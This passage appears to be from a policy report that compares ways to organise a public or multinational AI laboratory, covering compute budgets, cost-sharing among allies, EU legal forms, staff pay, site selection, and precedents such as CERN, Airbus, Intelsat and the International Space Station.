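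The proposed partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, so that enough researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute cash, computing time, data or staff, and would share the rights to use the models. A public commitment to responsible development would help attract researchers who dislike how companies work. Governments would oversee the partnership but leave its managers free to act quickly. The partnership would also pursue promising methods that need fewer chips than its rivals have, through many small experiments and a few large training runs.

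Most of this is sensible, but payment in kind worked badly at ITER and could cause similar trouble here if members supplied computers that did not work well together. It will also be difficult to make decisions quickly when thirty governments are paying.

### Chips, talent and cheaper methods

In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States, according to the memo. These counts come from an Epoch AI database of known computing clusters that misses much of the world's stock, so they are useful only for comparing countries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100 equivalents two months later, more than the memo's count for the entire United States.

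Even 79,000 H100s, working together at 40% of their rated speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 37 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The claim that bridge powers already have enough computing capacity to train a strong model is therefore plausible. But the chips are in several countries and other people are using them. No capacity would be left for the experiments that make a training run worth doing, or for trying again if the run failed.

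The memo assumed that five European gigafactories would be running by 2027, but according to Brookings, even the first will probably not operate until about mid-2028. A partnership that bought its own chips would have much more computing capacity. The small programme's half a gigawatt could run around 750,000 H100 equivalents, more than nine times the number the database lists for these G7 countries.

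The new chips would also be American, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. A partnership would therefore protect its members from losing access to a model, but they could still lose access to the next generation of chips.

Washington might also object to the partnership itself. The EU, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that Pax Silica signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was aimed at China's new AI organisation in Shanghai but did not name it, and Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a laboratory run by allies. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

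The allies have something to bargain with. South Korea and Taiwan account for 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, and Japan supplies materials and equipment that every advanced chip factory needs. Winter-Levy thinks such positions in the supply chain are valuable in almost any future. A country could use its position to negotiate guaranteed access to American models, which would cost much less than building its own laboratory. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects a related plan for European industry to integrate its strengths with American frontier laboratories. She calls it a recipe for further capture in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026).

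The memo's figure of 87 leading researchers with ties outside the United States and China is weaker evidence than it sounds. The count starts from the 100 most-cited people who tag themselves "machine learning" on Google Scholar. Citations build up over a career, and many of the younger engineers who train today's largest models publish little, so the list favours established academics. The count also includes any listed researchers from countries that would probably never join, such as Russia or Iran.

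A partnership would then have to rely on cheaper methods. Abecassis and colleagues say that bridge powers cannot match American or Chinese spending in the short term and do not need to, citing DeepSeek and Mistral. Since then, DeepSeek's founder has said that the company cannot afford to train the largest models. A partnership might still find a method that the big laboratories have missed, but those laboratories could copy any published discovery within months and run it on many more chips. Secrecy would be hard to maintain in a laboratory with dozens of member governments, and it would put off some of the researchers whom openness was supposed to attract.

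Winter-Levy's scenarios depend on how fast AI advances and on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, allies can use open models and have little need for a frontier laboratory. If progress is fast and the gap is large, they need one badly, because the US government will have strong reasons to restrict access to the best systems. But in that scenario the gap comes largely from access to huge amounts of computing power, which the partnership would lack. The partnership has the best chance of succeeding if large budgets matter less than they seem to and the leading companies still keep their methods from spreading.

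### An Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues propose a company modelled on Airbus instead of a research institute. European countries started Airbus in the late 1960s to compete with Boeing, and they divided the work. Britain made wings, Germany fuselages and Spain tail sections, while France did the avionics and final assembly. For AI, each country would nominate a company or public laboratory, such as Mistral in France or RIKEN in Japan. These would jointly do the first and most expensive stage of training, then sell access to the models through a single service. Each country would adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres.

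The company would start with two to four laboratories. A team of ten could build a first product in three months with 100,000 hours of GPU time, at a cost of about $150,000. That much GPU time is roughly a seven-hundredth of what a run of 10^26 operations would need, so the first product would have to be an improved version of an existing open model. Tan and colleagues accept this. They think there are plenty of adequate open models and that the harder problem is getting people to use them. They note that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France.

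Starting small would let governments find out whether they can work together before they spend billions. Two of the other rules also address common failures of public projects. No country would have a permanent quota of the work, and the company would have a plan for closing down if it did not deliver. The rule against quotas would be hard to keep, because the promise of local jobs was a large part of why governments kept paying for Airbus.

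A company that sells something needs less public money over time, and its customers have a reason to defend it. This would be an advantage over CERN-style funding if the company found customers. Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project that had many members but little capital and no single product. Airbus had a balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery, and binding orders from airlines.

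The comparison with aircraft has limits. An airliner can sell for decades, while an AI model is out of date within a year or two. Airbus bought engines for its first aircraft from General Electric, so a European champion can depend on an important American part. But the United States later challenged European governments' loans to Airbus, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed it to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. A similar dispute over AI would be more dangerous because Washington could also withhold chips.

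Brookings proposes that countries avoid competing over general-purpose models and concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where customers care who controls a system. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to these products in advance. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Half a percent of that would be €10 billion every year, as much as the total public money for all seven gigafactories. Such purchasing could sustain an industry, but it would do little for basic research or independent safety testing, which have no obvious customers.

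### What a coalition would pay

The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea have a combined output of about $35.7 trillion, compared with $32.6 trillion for the United States. The small programme would cost them 0.014% of it a year, the middle one 0.034% and the large one 0.28%. If they shared the cost in proportion to output, as CERN's members roughly do, each would pay the following every year:

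| Member | Share of the cost | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 64% | $3.2bn | $7.7bn | $64bn |
| Japan | 12% | $0.6bn | $1.5bn | $12bn |
| Britain | 12% | $0.6bn | $1.4bn | $12bn |
| Canada | 7% | $0.3bn | $0.8bn | $7bn |
| South Korea | 5% | $0.3bn | $0.6bn | $5bn |

The small programme would cost Britain between two and three times what it pays CERN. Britain and Japan would each pay about $12 billion a year for the large one. Either could run the middle programme alone for the same money, but the large one would give it a share in a laboratory eight times the size. All five could afford this, but it would be a lot to ask of finance ministers who already have to pay for ageing populations, higher interest and new weapons. The IMF's head of fiscal affairs listed these pressures in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026).

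At $100 billion, the coalition's large programme would also spend far less than companies do. According to Brookings, five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. However, the coalition's money could all go to one laboratory, while the companies compete with one another and have customers to serve.

The coalition could survive the departure of most individual members. If South Korea left, the others would each have to pay about 6% more to keep the budget the same, and if Britain or Japan left, about 14% more. If the EU left, the remaining four would have to pay nearly three times as much. They could still afford the small programme at 0.04% of their output and the middle one at 0.09%, but the large one would take 0.77%, close to the share the United States spent on NASA at its peak.

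## How a European institution would be set up

Governments that agreed to share the cost of a European laboratory would still have to choose its legal form, decide who controls it and find a site. The most detailed design is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations published in early 2025. The think tank recommends a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that runs a research programme together with states and companies. CAIRNE, the confederation of AI laboratories, wants a treaty organisation like CERN. A Joint Undertaking could probably open sooner, but a laboratory founded by treaty would be harder to close and would be outside the Commission's control.

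### Programme directors with wide discretion

The think tank took its research structure from ARPA (now DARPA), the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet. ARPA hires programme managers for a few years, gives each one a hard problem and a budget, and lets them choose which teams to fund.

A programme would start with an open call or a subject the laboratory's leaders had picked. A successful applicant would spend three months refining the plan with a panel of independent experts, who would then recommend whether to go ahead. If the leaders approved the programme, they would assign it to a lower or upper security tier. The director could then award grants, hire people and sign up partners with little further approval, subject to reviews at agreed milestones. The programme would end after five to seven years.

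Most lower-tier programmes would pay for work at universities, institutes and companies across Europe. Upper-tier programmes, such as research on cybersecurity that could also help attackers, would run in-house at a central site. Projects that need one team to work closely together for years, such as training a large model, would also run there. A separate group of "systems engineers" would connect the programmes with each other and with possible users. DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on such staff in 2017, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

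The institution would work on large models, applications, hardware, and basic research into how models behave and how to make them reliable. Basic research would get at least a quarter of both the computing and the staff budget, because leaders under pressure for quick results would otherwise neglect it. A quarter of the cluster that the think tank proposed in 2024 is about 100,000 chips, as many as in a whole gigafactory.

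AI changes a lot in five to seven years. A director who started a seven-year programme at the end of 2019 would have planned it before GPT-3 existed and would only be finishing it now. The milestone reviews would therefore need to allow changes to a programme's goal as well as check its progress.

The think tank would accept a success rate of around 10%, because a few breakthroughs could justify the rest. DARPA can work this way with a budget of $4.1 billion, but the European laboratory would spend around €11 billion a year in its first three years, and a 90% failure rate would give any finance minister who wanted to withdraw an argument for doing so. Failed programmes would waste less than that rate suggests, since most of the money would buy computers that all the programmes share. Britain and Germany have founded ARPA-style agencies, ARIA and SPRIND, but the think tank considers it too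 early to judge their results.

### Who would control it

Each member country would have one political representative on the governing board, and the Commission might get a seat to break ties. The board would appoint and dismiss the executive director, admit new members and approve the most important decisions about building and releasing models. It would get a report every quarter but stay out of daily management. The executive director would choose the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations, but would need the board's permission to add layers of management.

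Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians but could not overrule the member countries. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which models to scale up or release, and check that staff followed the safety rules. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would nominate their own successors, subject to the governing board's approval. This would make it harder for governments to fill the board with allies, but the board could become insular over twenty years.

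CERN's members each send a scientist as well as a government delegate, while the think tank wants a board of politicians only. It argues that AI is already political, and that a board that only looked neutral would be open to covert influence. This seems right for decisions about releasing a powerful model, which involve security and money as much as science. It is less convincing for choosing research, where a board without scientists would depend heavily on its advisers.

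The think tank suggests weighting votes partly by contribution but gives no formula. Suppose the 27 EU countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada all joined, paid in proportion to their output, and divided half of the votes equally and half by contribution. Germany, Britain, France and Italy would then pay about 53% of the budget but hold about 33% of the votes, just too few to block a decision that needed a two-thirds majority. If votes depended only on contributions, Germany, Britain and one medium-sized country such as Belgium could block it. The large payers will probably insist on something close to this second arrangement.

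The laboratory's members would also agree in advance to introduce new controls, such as wider security clearances, stricter vetting or moving more work to the central site, if models reached certain capabilities. Thirty governments would find these controls much easier to negotiate before an emergency than during one.

### Releasing models

The rules for releasing models would tighten as the models became more capable. At first the laboratory would publish them openly, so that small companies could build on them for free. Once a model looked too dangerous to release openly, for instance because it could help someone design a biological weapon, the laboratory would license its files to vetted companies in return for research funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them through a new product team.

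Licensing is the weakest part of this plan. Each licensed company would hold a complete copy of the model, so the model would be only as secure as the most careless company. Keeping the model in-house would avoid that, but the laboratory would then need chips to serve customers, and the €30–35 billion budget does not include them. It would also be competing with European companies such as Mistral. The Centre for Future Generations expects that the income could exceed the cost of the research programmes. If so, the models with the greatest risks would also earn the most, and members hoping for a share of the revenue would decide whether to sell.

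### Members outside the EU

The think tank wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, along with the non-EU countries of the European Economic Area, such as Norway. London, Zurich and Toronto are important centres of AI research, and all three countries could contribute substantial funds. As full members they would vote and have access to upper-tier work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud.

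A country that wanted to join later would work with an existing member as its sponsor, a method the think tank borrowed from a digital trade agreement that includes Singapore. Admission rules and other strategic decisions could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. The board could suspend a member's voting rights or restrict its access to sensitive technology, and could expel it for a serious breach such as passing on secrets.

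These tiers would keep out untrusted outsiders, but a Joint Undertaking might also include members that the others don't trust. An EU body that depends on the common budget would find it very hard to refuse an EU member state, even one whose government the others suspected of leaking secrets to Russia or China. The founders of a treaty organisation, by contrast, could choose their partners.

Non-EU countries also have a less secure place in EU bodies. They normally join a Joint Undertaking by associating with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Commission kept Britain out of the programme from 2021 to 2023 because of a dispute over Northern Ireland, and kept Switzerland from full association for longer because of one over its wider relations with the EU. Both countries remained full members of CERN during these disputes.

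### Creating a Joint Undertaking

Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to set up Joint Undertakings for research. The process has six steps:

1. The Commission drafts a regulation that sets out the body's task, members, budget, voting rules and closing date.
2. The European Parliament and the EU's Economic and Social Committee give their opinions, which are not binding.
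3. National ministers vote in the Council. They need a qualified majority, which is 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population, so one government cannot block the plan.
4. The EU contributes from the research and digital programmes in its long-term budget, and participating states promise to add their own money. Companies can join too, and often pay in kind.
5. The governing board appoints an executive director and adopts a work plan every year. The Commission manages the body until it has enough staff to handle its own money.
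6. EU auditors check the accounts each year. The body closes on the date in its regulation unless the Council extends it.

The think tank commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit group, to carry out a legal comparison of six existing organisations. The group concluded that a Joint Undertaking would fit best if the EU adapted it to the laboratory's needs. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, own computers, develop commercial products and, if its board agrees, share profits among its members. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, has no legal personality of its own and cannot do joint research with companies.

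The main attraction is speed. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it in January 2018. It became independent of the Commission only in September 2020, but had already chosen the sites for its first machines. The gigafactories have been slower, even though EuroHPC already existed to run the scheme. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, the EU adopted the necessary regulation at the beginning of 2026, and the Commission opened bidding six months later, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The first should be running in mid-2028, more than three years after the announcement. Ten months is therefore a fair estimate of the time needed to pass the regulation, but too short an estimate for opening a laboratory.

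Control is a bigger difficulty, because the Commission usually holds half the votes in a Joint Undertaking that it funds together with member states, while the think tank would give it one seat at most. The regulation could allow this in principle, but the Commission writes the first draft, so it would have to volunteer to give up its usual power over EU money.

### What a treaty would change

| | Joint Undertaking | Treaty organisation |
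|---|---|---|
| Founders | EU ministers, on a proposal from the Commission | Governments that sign and parliaments that ratify |
| Time needed | About a year for the regulation, then one or two more to become independent | Four years for CERN, ten for the European Southern Observatory |
| Members | EU countries and associated countries | Whichever countries the founders accept |
| Commission's role | Proposes it, pays part of the cost and usually holds half of the votes | None, unless the members invite it |
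| Staff | EU employment rules, unless the regulation makes an exception | Its own employment rules |
| If nobody acts | Closes on a fixed date | Continues |

The last row matters most for a twenty-year programme. Large science projects survived when stopping them took a deliberate decision. A Joint Undertaking would end unless the Commission proposed an extension and ministers approved it, probably twice in twenty years. The EU has generally renewed its Joint Undertakings, but an expensive laboratory that was behind its competitors would be easy to let expire.

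A treaty does not guarantee long-term money by itself. CERN's members can now leave in less than two years. The Centre for Future Generations says they commit for at least seven, but that rule applied only to the organisation's first seven years. A new treaty could set a longer minimum, and ten years would cover two full sets of chips.

Delay is the strongest argument against a treaty. If the largest AI sites kept up the pace of the past two years, they would grow about elevenfold during two extra years of negotiations. However, CERN started work before its treaty took effect in 1954. Eleven governments signed an interim agreement in February 1952, chose Geneva that October and set design teams to work. European governments could also open a laboratory with rented chips or time on public supercomputers while their parliaments ratified a treaty. But a working interim laboratory could make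 the treaty seem less urgent, and the laboratory could stay temporary and small.

Governments could also set up a company that they own together. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German non-profit company with shareholders from a dozen countries, whose governments signed a convention to support it. Such a company can hire and buy under ordinary national law and does not have to close on a fixed date. It needs an agreement between governments, but not a new international organisation with its own immunities and employment rules.

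A Joint Undertaking would be enough for the small programme if its main purpose were to give scientists computing time, since EuroHPC already does this. A laboratory that keeps secrets and must last for decades needs a treaty, or at least a jointly owned company, because it must be able to choose its members and survive a change of priorities in Brussels.

### CAIRNE's complaint

Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, accuse the Commission of "playing with words" by attaching the name of a popular idea to projects that have almost nothing in common with CERN. They list six features that made CERN successful, which the table compares with the think tank's design and the two Commission projects they criticise.

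| CERN's features, according to CAIRNE | Think tank's design | RAISE | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty between governments | No, an EU regulation | No, part of the EU's research programme | No, an EU regulation |
| Public money only, and independence from companies, single states and the Commission | Partly, because companies would pay some of the cost and advise | No, the Commission runs it | No, companies are to pay two-thirds |
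| A scientist and a government delegate from each country | Government delegates only | No | No |
| Large and stable funding under the treaty | Large for three years, with nothing binding afterwards | €107 million for a pilot | A single payment |
| People and equipment in one place | One main site, with hubs elsewhere | No, a virtual institute | Up to seven sites |
| Researchers who visit and take their knowledge home | Yes, through partner networks | Mostly grants for work elsewhere | No |

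The complaint is fair. Open Future reports that the tender for the gigafactories calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". That is close to the opposite of CERN. Hoos and Irgens describe the Commission's programme for AI in science as mostly a set of calls for research proposals.

The list is less useful as a recipe because it comes from a single success. ITER also has a treaty, public money and one site, but it is many years late. The list also leaves out pay and speed, which mattered less for a physics laboratory without commercial rivals. Evidence from other projects best supports the treaty and stable funding, since projects that depended on yearly votes were much easier to cancel.

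EDIRAS, the distributed institute that the Commission's science advisers proposed, would gain little from a single site, because its users would need computing time, good data and advice close to where they already work. It would still need steady funding, because a scientist who builds a project around a shared computer cannot continue it if the computer shuts down.

The €107 million for RAISE's pilot would fund the small programme for less than nine days. The Commission has also promised €600 million from Horizon Europe for scientists' access to computing, which would fund the programme for about seven weeks. These grants are useful, but universities already apply for similar ones. An institute needs its own staff and machines to offer anything new.

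### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is closer to what CAIRNE wants, because its seven governments have acted as the coalition of willing EU states that Hoos and Irgens had called for. The laboratory will be open and non-profit and will look for new kinds of AI, such as models of how the physical world behaves, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a FrenchWeb article. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

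The seven countries would pool over €1 billion and 100 million GPU-hours a year, Le Fil IA reports. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

100,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 11,400 chips running all year

One planned gigafactory would have 100,000 chips, nearly nine times as many, and the think tank's cluster would have 35 times as many. However, when bidding for the gigafactories opened in July, only about €1 billion of the intended €30 billion in funding was firm (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

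The allocation is enough to train one fairly strong model a year. If the chips are about as fast as an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million GPU-hours. The run would occupy all the chips for more than eight months and leave 30 million hours for everything else. The chips would also have to be in one place and free of other users, which is unlikely if the hours come from public supercomputers in several countries.

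EFAI's size suits its stated aim better than it would suit competing with the leading companies. Researchers can test a new type of model in many small runs, and 11,400 chips are far more than any university department has. But some methods show their advantage only in large runs. The laboratory would need a bigger partner to test a promising method at scale, and most organisations with enough chips are American companies.

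If the just over €1 billion has to last five years, as the private partners' €800 million does, the laboratory will have a little over €200 million a year, less than a twentieth of the small programme's budget. The private money alone could pay 320 people at the average salary in the think tank's plan. Each would have about 36 chips, compared with 133 per employee in that plan.

Companies appear to supply most of the cash, which conflicts with CAIRNE's demand for public money only. They cannot expect a non-profit to pay dividends or open research to give them exclusive rights, so they probably benefit mainly from contact with good researchers and an early understanding of the results. Those may be good reasons to pay for five years, but a company that loses interest can stop much more easily than a government bound by treaty. The seven governments could use those five years to negotiate permanent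 funding.

### Pay

Pay is the most likely cause of early failure for a public laboratory. The Council regulation that governs EuroHPC applies the EU's staff rules to it, contrary to the Centre for Future Generations' claim that a Joint Undertaking may set its own employment conditions and that EuroHPC chose restrictive ones voluntarily. Ministers would therefore have to write an exception to those rules into the new laboratory's regulation, and other EU bodies would ask for the same treatment.

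The most senior EU officials have basic salaries of roughly €300,000 a year, well below the €500,000 average in the think tank's plan. EuroHPC had trouble hiring even for ordinary posts. In 2023 it could recruit only 21 more people, bringing its staff to 36, and it blamed a shortage of administrators and specialised experts. The EU's AI Office also struggled to find a lead scientific adviser. Britain's AI Safety Institute hired more successfully because it operated like a start-up inside the government and avoided many of the usual hiring rules.

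A treaty organisation has an advantage in pay that the think tank does not mention. CERN's employees pay no national income tax on their salaries. In Germany, a tax-free salary of €300,000 is worth about the same as a taxed one of a little over €500,000. An AI laboratory with the same exemption could make reasonable offers at much lower cost to its own budget, though the host country would lose the tax. It still couldn't offer employees shares that might make them rich.

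Special salaries can also cause disputes among a laboratory's staff. The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment near Oxford, was a Joint Undertaking under the EU's nuclear treaty. Its British staff worked for the UK Atomic Energy Authority and earned far less than colleagues whom the European Commission employed for similar work. They went to court, and in 1996 European judges found the difference unjustified. An AI laboratory that borrowed staff from national institutes while paying its own recruits €500,000 would risk a similar dispute. Paying people according to their job, whoever formally employs them, would be safer.

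### Fair return and the choice of site

Fair return is the expectation that a member gets contracts and jobs in proportion to what it pays. The think tank warns that countries with too much influence over research funding would favour their own industries, so it proposes letting programme directors choose projects. It recommends the European Space Agency as a model because the agency separates its council's strategic decisions from its director general's daily management. But the agency is also Europe's best-known example of fair return, since it formally allocates contracts to members in proportion to their contributions.

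An AI laboratory could not offer its members much of a financial return. The think tank's cluster would cost €6.3–7.2 billion a year over twenty years, including €1.5 billion a year for staff. Even if the laboratory divided all its staff spending among members in proportion to their contributions, each would get back only 21–24 cents per euro contributed. Most of the rest would go to chip suppliers outside Europe. Members should therefore agree at the start to count computing time and access to models as their return. The distributed research programmes could supply some local jobs, as long as directors remained free to turn down weak proposals.

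Choosing a site could delay the laboratory's start. European governments argued for about two years over where to build JET before settling on the British site in October 1977. In 2017 they had to choose a new home for the European Medicines Agency, which was leaving London because of Brexit. Amsterdam and Milan tied after three rounds of voting, so ministers drew lots. Drawing lots did little harm to an agency that mainly needs offices, but a data centre has to be built where there is enough power.

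EuroHPC, which has its headquarters in Luxembourg, uses a better method. Countries compete to host each machine by offering to provide a building, electricity and part of the funding. An AI laboratory could choose sites for its computers in the same way, whether it had one large site or several. The researchers' campus would be harder to place because it would bring the prestige and most of the well-paid jobs. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that host countries could pay for some of their own infrastructure. Asking candidates to commit that money before the vote would reduce the number of bids.

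## How a joint US and European programme would be set up

A joint programme would cost each side less than a separate one and would make Europe a partner of the United States, which controls the supply of AI chips. If the two paid in proportion to their economic output, the United States would pay about 60% and the EU 40%. The middle programme would then cost the EU $4.8 billion a year, about what the small one would cost it alone. Sharing control would be harder than sharing the cost. The satellite organisation Intelsat and the International Space Station show what arrangements the United States has accepted when it led a project and Europe paid a smaller part.

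### Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Congress had created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to set up the network with other countries. American officials first thought Comsat might sign a separate agreement with each country. But according to Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025), the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation instead.

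The United States and European governments had different reasons for joining Intelsat. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), Washington wanted a quick success in the space race, influence in developing countries, and a way to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network that served only rich countries. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they settled for access to American know-how and a say in how the network was run.

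Each member owned a share of the satellites equal to its share of their cost. Negotiators based the first shares on each country's likely use of the network, which they estimated from its international telephone traffic. The annex to the treaty gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966). Hadshar puts the American share at 60.1%.

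Each member had votes equal to its percentage share, and a 1.5% share was enough for a seat on the governing committee. The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. But if the committee could not agree within 60 days, 8.5 points became enough for several of these decisions, so the Europeans could delay those but not block them. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share above half.

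The treaty also limited the members' risks. It put the cost at $200 million, and no member had to help pay for anything beyond that. Contracts went to the best bid, and the committee considered where the work would be done only when bids were about equally good. This was a weak form of fair return, and it suited American manufacturers, which had the best technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

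The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for initial control. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), each member's ownership share was based on its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors. The United States could therefore block a decision only if at least three other governors refused to support it. An international staff had taken over management from Comsat by 1979.

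As other countries used Intelsat's satellites more, the American share fell to 19% by 1996, still the largest, according to GAO. By then the United States had turned against Intelsat. In *Telecommunications*, a statement to Congress, Hecker (2005) recounts that President Reagan opened the market to private satellite companies in 1984. The new companies complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, and that many of its owners also decided which satellite operators could enter their countries. Some of Intelsat's members thought it made decisions too slowly to compete.

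Congress made Intelsat's privatisation a condition of full access to the American market, which a U.S. Senate report called the most lucrative in the world. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its business to a private company, and its members received shares in proportion to their investment.

Intelsat lasted 37 years as a public body, much longer than an AI programme would need. But its customers paid for the satellites, and it had almost no competition for more than a decade. A joint AI laboratory would have private rivals from its first day, so if it sold its models, it would immediately face the complaints that ended Intelsat's time as a public body.

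### The International Space Station: barter instead of cash

President Reagan invited American allies to help build a space station in 1984. The United States, Canada, Japan and a group of European countries signed an intergovernmental agreement in 1988, and a new one in 1998 brought in Russia and raised the number of governments to fifteen. The 1998 agreement sets out the main rights and duties, and separate memoranda between NASA and each partner's space agency cover the details.

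Each partner in the International Space Station owns the parts it supplies and keeps legal authority over them. The agencies try to decide by consensus, but NASA leads the programme and can usually decide if they cannot agree. The station has no common budget. Every partner pays for its own hardware, and the partners settle shared costs by barter where they can. Europe, for example, owes 8.3% of the shared operating costs outside the Russian section and receives 8.3% of the shared resources, such as astronauts' time. It covered its share by sending five cargo ships to the station and later by building the service module for NASA's Orion spacecraft. It also built two connecting modules in return for the shuttle launch of its laboratory, Columbus.

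Barter kept European money in European factories, but the Europeans still depended on American decisions. In 2001 the United States dropped a living module and a rescue craft to save money. This held the permanent crew at three until 2009 and gave the partners much less research time than they had expected. Columbus did not reach the station until 2008, partly because NASA had grounded the shuttles after losing one in 2003.

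The agreement gives little protection against a hostile parliament, because each partner's payments depend on its normal budget process. In June 1993 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to cancel the space station by 216 votes to 215. The next day it voted by a wide margin to end the Superconducting Super Collider. The station, unlike the collider, had foreign partners that had signed an agreement and were already designing and building hardware. This may have decided the station vote, but with a margin of one, many other factors could have done so too. Later that year President Clinton invited Russia to join, which gave the station a purpose in foreign policy, and an attempt to cancel it in 1994 failed by 123 votes.

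Barter could work better for AI than it has at ITER, where partners supply parts that have to fit together. Computing time is easy to measure, and a cluster in Finland can run one experiment while a cluster in Tennessee runs another. Each side could buy and own its machines and promise the other a set number of chip-hours a year. The partners would need a conversion rate between generations of chips, and a single large training run would still need one big cluster.

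### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, MacAskill drafted a treaty based on the satellite precedent. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works, describes the plan as work in progress and says many of the details are probably wrong. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines strictly as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

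Under the plan, nine countries would found the programme. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important suppliers to the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join later. France is not a founder either, and the EU could join only after the programme is founded.

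The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to ownership, but companies would have none. Countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board. If the eight founders divided their 15% by economic output, New Zealand would own about 0.2% and would not get a seat.

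Under these shares, allies would contribute little for the size of their economies. The eight smaller founders have a combined output of about $22 trillion, two-thirds of America's, but would pay less than a third as much as the United States. In the large programme, they would contribute $15 billion a year and the United States $52 billion. The United States would pay even more if the paying members had to cover the 10% that the project gives away.

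Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, the outline requires two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, if companies bought all of the 23% and only shares with votes counted, the United States could also make major decisions alone, because it would have more than two-thirds of the votes. If governments bought the 23% instead, the allies together could block any major decision.

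The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. Half of its computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 operations without the project's permission. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than a tenth of that, so members would probably have to lower the limit to give the project the monopoly MacAskill wants.

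Countries outside the project would count as "in good standing" if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to models, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would shut other countries out of AI-related trade. These terms give a small economy a strong incentive to comply but might not persuade China, which has its own models and many customers.

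Like Intelsat's first treaty, this one would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The promise of later talks would help Europe less than it did in 1964. Hadshar notes that everyone then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could expect a better deal if they waited. But the first country to build AGI might become much stronger before the talks began. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to go beyond AGI to superintelligence might be able to automate almost the whole economy and disarm other military powers, though it calls this speculative. Allies that take this possibility seriously should ask for their permanent voting rights at the start.

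### A voting rule for two unequal partners

If the United States paid 60% of the budget and the EU 40%, the result of a vote would depend on the voting rule and on whether the EU voted as one member or its 27 countries voted separately.

| Rule | EU votes as one | EU countries vote separately |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, weighted by contribution | The United States decides alone | The United States decides alone |
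| Two-thirds majority, weighted by contribution | Each side has a veto | The United States needs Germany, or France and one medium-sized country |
| One country, one vote | One vote each, so neither can win alone | The Europeans win by 27 votes to 1 |

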